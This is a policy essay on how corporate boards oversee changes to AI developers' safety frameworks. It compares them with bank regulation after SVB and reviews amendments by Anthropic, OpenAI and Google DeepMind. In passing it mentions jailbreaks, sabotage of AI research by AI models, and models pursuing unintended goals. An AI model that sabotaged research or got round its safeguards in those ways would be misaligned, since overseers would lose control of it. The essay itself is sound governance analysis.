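An AI developer could make a breach of its risk limit disappear in much the same way. Suppose the invented developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that breaks into at least half of the well-defended systems in a test. A new model breaks into eleven of twenty. The executives then decide that four of the systems it broke into weren't well defended, and remove them from the test. The score falls from 55% to seven out of sixteen, or 44%, and the framework no longer requires the stronger safeguards.

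Neither the model's capabilities nor the framework's text has changed, so directors who vote only on amendments have nothing to vote on. The same is true when an officer reads a threshold narrowly.

**The comparison is imperfect because the executives might be right.** AI model testing is a young science, and some of the four systems may really have had absurdly weak passwords. Banks also have good reasons to update their models, but they can check a new assumption against years of deposit records. An AI developer has much less evidence for judging whether a correction is honest or just convenient.

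Errors in a bank's risk model also come to light sooner than errors in an AI developer's assessment of its model. When interest rates rose in 2022, SVB's securities lost value regardless of what its model assumed about deposits, and Federal Reserve staff could compare its unrealised losses with those of other banks. If an AI developer wrongly decides that a model can't break into well-defended systems, outsiders might not find out until someone uses the model for an attack.

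A developer's board could protect itself with fairly little effort by requiring its approval for any change to a test, an assumption or a definition that turns a failed result into a pass, and by asking to see the results under both the old and new methods. In the example, the directors would see 55% next to 44% and could ask an outside tester about the four systems. The rule would be harder to apply if executives changed the test before running it, so an internal auditor should check for such changes.

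### Do these rules turn directors into checkers of paperwork?

Bankers have long complained that regulators give boards too much paperwork, and the OCC's current leadership agrees. In December 2025, the agency proposed raising the size threshold for the Heightened Standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of institutions covered from 38 to eight. The OCC criticised the "expansive administrative role" that the standards give directors and argued that boards would do better to spend their time on strategy, serious risks and the performance of senior managers (Federal Register, 2025).

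The proposal cites Jeremy Newell's testimony to Congress after SVB's failure, in which he argued that supervisors had focused too much on banks' processes and too little on their finances and risks. Mondaq's commentary *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* welcomes the proposal and criticizes the standards because the OCC can interpret them almost any way it likes.

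The OCC doesn't appear to have adopted the higher threshold. A website that tracks federal regulations still listed the guidelines' threshold as $50 billion on 24 August 2026. The Art of Service's *OCC Heightened Standards (12 CFR Part 30, Appendix D)*, a compliance vendor's page, listed the standards as in force on 25 September. The OCC had also asked whether it should rescind the guidelines completely.

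The OCC has loosened other rules. In March 2026, it rescinded guidelines that required large banks to plan how they would recover from severe stress. Comptroller Jonathan Gould said the guidelines distracted banks from "the real work of running a safe and sound institution", according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026).

In August, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Under the new rule, which took effect on 2 November, examiners can formally demand that a bank correct a practice only if the practice breaks a banking law, or is imprudent and has caused or could reasonably cause material financial harm. They can mention smaller weaknesses informally, but the bank doesn't have to report these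 to its board, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

The rule measures harm by a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026) points out that these are all the standard components of a bank's rating except the quality of its management. Examiners who think a board is weak will therefore have to connect that weakness to a likely financial loss.

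The SVB case supports both sides of this argument. Supervisors wrote findings about governance while the bank's interest-rate risk grew, which is what Newell complained about. But they also waited because the bank's finances looked healthy, and the new rule could encourage examiners to wait again because it requires a link to financial harm. The rule lets them act on reasonably foreseeable harm, so much will depend on how willing they are to act before a bank's finances weaken.

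AI developers face the same problem on a smaller scale, since a board can spend its time on minor edits and never see changes to the tests. The board could instead follow the OCC's standards and vote only on significant changes, as long as those include changes to the tests. Someone other than the executive who wants a change should decide whether it is significant.

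## What happened when boards approved looser frameworks?

Anthropic's board must approve every change to the company's safety framework, but the framework has still become looser. In February 2026, the company dropped its general commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, the biggest loosening in the policy's history. OpenAI loosened parts of its framework in April 2025 without saying whether its board had voted, and explained the changes about as fully as Anthropic did. Neither company's published log shows how any director voted.

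### Anthropic's eight amendments

Anthropic has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The first version required board approval for changes, so the directors presumably approved all eight, though the changelog records no votes. The last column of the table shows each amendment's likely effect, which sometimes differs from Anthropic's description.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
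|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; less frequent and less prescriptive testing | Mixed |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Fewer kinds of insider covered by the security standard | Loosened |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general commitment to pause; new risk reports and public safety goals | Loosened on safeguards, tightened on reporting |
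| 3.1 (April 2026) | New wording for the AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too | Mostly clarified |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews | Tightened |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted reports; the company must disclose redactions | Mostly loosened |

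Version 2.0 also reduced the board's role. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests for dangerous capabilities in advance because, it said, the best tests changed too often for the board to pre-approve them. This was sensible for such a young science, but board approval is the kind of check that might have caught Silicon Valley Bank's change to its risk model.

### The narrower security standard of May 2025

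Version 2.2 narrowed the security rules in ASL-3, Anthropic's safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The rules protect a model's weights, the files needed to run a copy of it. Previously, the only insiders they did not require protection against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The amendment extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

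Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. Its weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) was more likely to make this possible than theft. Few employees could steal the model's weights. For models that automate AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI than about theft.

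The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because one thief could put the weights online for everyone. Anthropic also narrowed the standard at about the time it first had to meet it. Its post on version 3.0 dates its first use of the ASL-3 safeguards to the same month (Anthropic, 2026). The timing doesn't make its reasons wrong, but a director should have asked about it.

Anthropic's changelog lists no later amendment restoring the protection. The current policy calls for strong protection against malicious insiders at the AI research threshold, but only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

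### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this implied a pause whenever the company couldn't meet its standard. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that implied commitment to pause.

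The first version of the old commitment let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

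Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can do the work of its entire research staff, but can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If no competitor is close to building such a model, Anthropic must delay while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But if even one careless competitor is close behind, neither rule requires a delay.

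Anthropic could then go ahead, though the board and the Trust would have to approve its risk report if the competitor's risks were a major part of its case. Directors therefore get a vote in roughly the situation where the policy no longer determines the decision. They may use it well, but a vote on whether to continue is much weaker than a requirement to stop.

#### Anthropic's reasons

The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences and a link to the post, where Anthropic admits that parts of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still unclear.

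Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the company thought some of the safeguards it might need later were impossible for one developer. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

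Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic published them before any model made a decision necessary. But the post doesn't mention the board or the Trust, so readers can't tell whether the directors questioned the argument, asked for changes or heard from anyone who disagreed.

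The explanation also has gaps. The rewrite removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy, along with its references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund note that the new text doesn't explain why. (Cyber operations had never been a formal category, but Anthropic had listed them as under assessment.)

#### The reaction

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described the old promises to pause as "implied", while others think they were stronger than that. Anthropic's changelog supports the stronger reading. In October 2024 it referred to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It was reasonable to read that as a promise, although the exception made it weaker than it sounded.

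Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite and then became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting high risk will attract less attention than a broken promise to pause. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. But Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards, and they would rather it be honest than leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They suggest that Anthropic could have required board approval to release models above a certain capability level.

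The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin was less forgiving. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in October 2026 he included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied at length, listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting California's SB 53 and delaying its model Mythos. The exchange shows that critics hold the company and its chief executive responsible. Although Amodei is also a director, the argument was not about how the board had voted.

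In February, Anthropic set a public goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is encouraging early evidence that the new public goals work, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success. Williams and Freund had warned that the company would be "grading its own homework".

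### Four revisions in fourteen weeks

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026.

Anthropic's April changes partly addressed criticism of version 3.0, though the company may have made them for other reasons. Williams and Freund had thought it unclear whether Anthropic would ever pause under that version if it couldn't meet its remaining commitments. Version 3.1 added that the company might pause even where the rules about competitors don't require it. This is a helpful statement of intent, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

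Critics had also complained that independent reviews of risk reports were compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand a review and veto the choice of reviewer. The policy required amendments like this one to be proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so they asked the board to limit their own control. A board that approves everything executives propose can still approve a stricter policy if the executives want one.

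In version 3.3 of its framework, Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The definition in version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new definition is stricter in one way, because it includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. But the model must now be able to replace the world-leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit, and Anthropic thinks there are only hundreds of these people. A model that greatly helped a team but couldn't replace such a specialist might have met the old definition and not the new one.

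Version 3.4 made it harder to reach the threshold for automated AI research. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed, but AI tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic clarified that this wouldn't count because the threshold is meant to capture self-reinforcing, accelerating progress. A model could still reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

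Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold. Both of the rules that can require a delay apply only to highly capable models, as does the rule that requires an outside review when a published risk report leaves out important information. By narrowing the definition, the board therefore limited the circumstances in which Anthropic must wait or let outsiders check its work.

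Under the same amendment, Anthropic no longer promises an unredacted risk report to all employees with regular clearance. It now promises one to at least 200 people and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. The security concern is fair, but the change leaves fewer people who could notice if the public version were misleading. In return, Anthropic must now disclose where it has redacted the public version, which it was already doing.

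### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI made its changes under a procedure that gives the chief executive the final decision. The most discussed change removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks, because OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means killing or badly injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

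The company still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations, but under other policies. The framework would therefore not require special safeguards before the release of an extremely persuasive model.

The removal wasn't very controversial among safety researchers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post that mostly criticizes the new version, supports the removal despite some concerns about manipulation and deception. It also welcomes the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, because the company would have to admit publicly what it was doing. But the author doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more careful than the rival, as the clause requires.

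This clause is more than a clarification, although OpenAI's change log lists it as one. It adds conditions that protect the public, but it also specifies when executives may require weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's list of twelve key changes doesn't include another loosening. The earlier framework stated that qualified, independent third parties would audit the company's test results. The new one provides for outside testing only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. The forum post claims that OpenAI had ignored the old promise and calls the new wording "weaker but more honest". Williams and Freund defend Anthropic in much the same way.

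The revision made some parts of the framework stricter. According to the forum post, the old framework had one sentence on models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The new one requires safeguards against such models when OpenAI widely uses a system with High cyber capabilities inside the company.

Little is public about what the Safety and Security Committee did. Neither the framework nor its change log mentions whether the committee discussed this revision, asked for changes or approved it, though it may have done all three.

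OpenAI's current rewrite of its Preparedness Framework may prove more informative. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company presented the rewrite as part of a wider tightening of its standards, not just a response to the Hugging Face breach. If the new version loosens anything, readers can check whether OpenAI identifies who approved the change.

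### A Google DeepMind revision

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new version added harmful manipulation to the capabilities the company tracks, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It also extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. Google DeepMind explained the changes in a blog post but did not say that Alphabet's directors had voted on them.

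This revision mostly tightened the framework, so it isn't an example of loosening without a vote. But it suggests that executives sometimes make a framework stricter without a public promise of board approval.

### Five questions about each change

| Change | Was there a board vote? | Were reasons published? | Did a director or trustee dissent publicly? | Did anyone with standing challenge it? | Was it reversed? |
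|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Required, but not recorded in the log | Yes, in the log | Unknown | Unknown | Not by July 2026 |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Required, but not recorded in the log | Yes, in a blog post, with gaps | Unknown | Unknown | Not by July 2026 |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | Required, but not recorded in the log | Yes, in the log, some very briefly | Unknown | Unknown | No reversal listed, but 3.4 reworded a threshold that 3.1 had changed |
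| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | None stated | Yes, in the framework, with gaps | Unknown | Unknown | Not yet; a rewrite is under way |
| Google DeepMind's third version (September 2025) | None stated | Yes, in a blog post | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A director could have voted against an amendment without telling the public, and a stockholder could have asked for the minutes without filing a lawsuit, so "unknown" doesn't rule out either one. California and four nonprofits filed suits in November 2026 over the companies' conduct, but according to the reported claims, they aren't asking a court to undo an amendment. Such a challenge would be hard to win, because Delaware law protects most informed decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest.

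Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust, and the company plans to repeat the report every year, so the trustees have a regular opportunity to object in public. They could also remove the directors they elect, though NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Removing directors over one amendment would be drastic, so a trustee who mildly disagreed would probably just say so in private.

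### Did the votes make a difference?

The main defence of board votes is that they force executives to give reasons and leave a record. These cases offer only limited support for the claim about reasons, since all three developers published reasons whether or not they promised a board vote. On nuclear risk, OpenAI explained more than Anthropic did. When OpenAI stopped fully tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities, it wrote that it couldn't properly study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting and that fissile material is hard to get. Anthropic removed the same risks under a policy that required a board vote, and gave no reason in the new text.

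A vote may have forced Anthropic's executives to give the directors fuller reasons. If so, those reasons are in the board papers, as is the record of the vote. A stockholder might be able to get those papers, but the public can't. A changelog is useful, but a company can publish one without a board vote.

Votes could also have an effect that wouldn't appear in any changelog. Executives who need the board's approval may drop a proposal they expect to lose, or soften it after a difficult conversation with a director. For example, Anthropic's executives might have wanted to weaken the existing ASL-3 safeguards in February 2026 and decided that the board would never accept it. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a proposal dropped in private wouldn't leave any.

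Critics argue that boards simply ratify what executives propose. This is plausible at Anthropic, where policy amendments have to start with the chief executive and an officer of the company. The forum post is even more sceptical about OpenAI, and predicts that neither the board nor its committee would object to what the leadership wanted, and that any objection would fail. The committee chair's later testimony about delays to models is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. But the testimony concerned particular models, and delaying a model is easier than blocking a new policy that the chief executive supports.

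Anthropic's eight approved amendments don't show how often its board rejects proposals. Even a board that rejected one proposal in five would approve eight in a row about 17% of the time, if each decision were independent. The changelog also lists only amendments that became new versions, so it would look the same whether the board had rejected no proposals or ten.

Comparing the companies doesn't reveal much about the effect of board approval either. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their leaders, owners and commercial position, and any of these could matter more than a clause about board approval. The comparison includes only one major revision at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, too few to reliably separate the effect of a vote from everything else.

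Although the sample is small, version 3.0 is enough to show that a board-approval clause won't always prevent a developer from giving up a central safety commitment. A single rejected proposal would likewise be enough to disprove the claim that directors never stop anything, and Anthropic could publish one without revealing much about its models.
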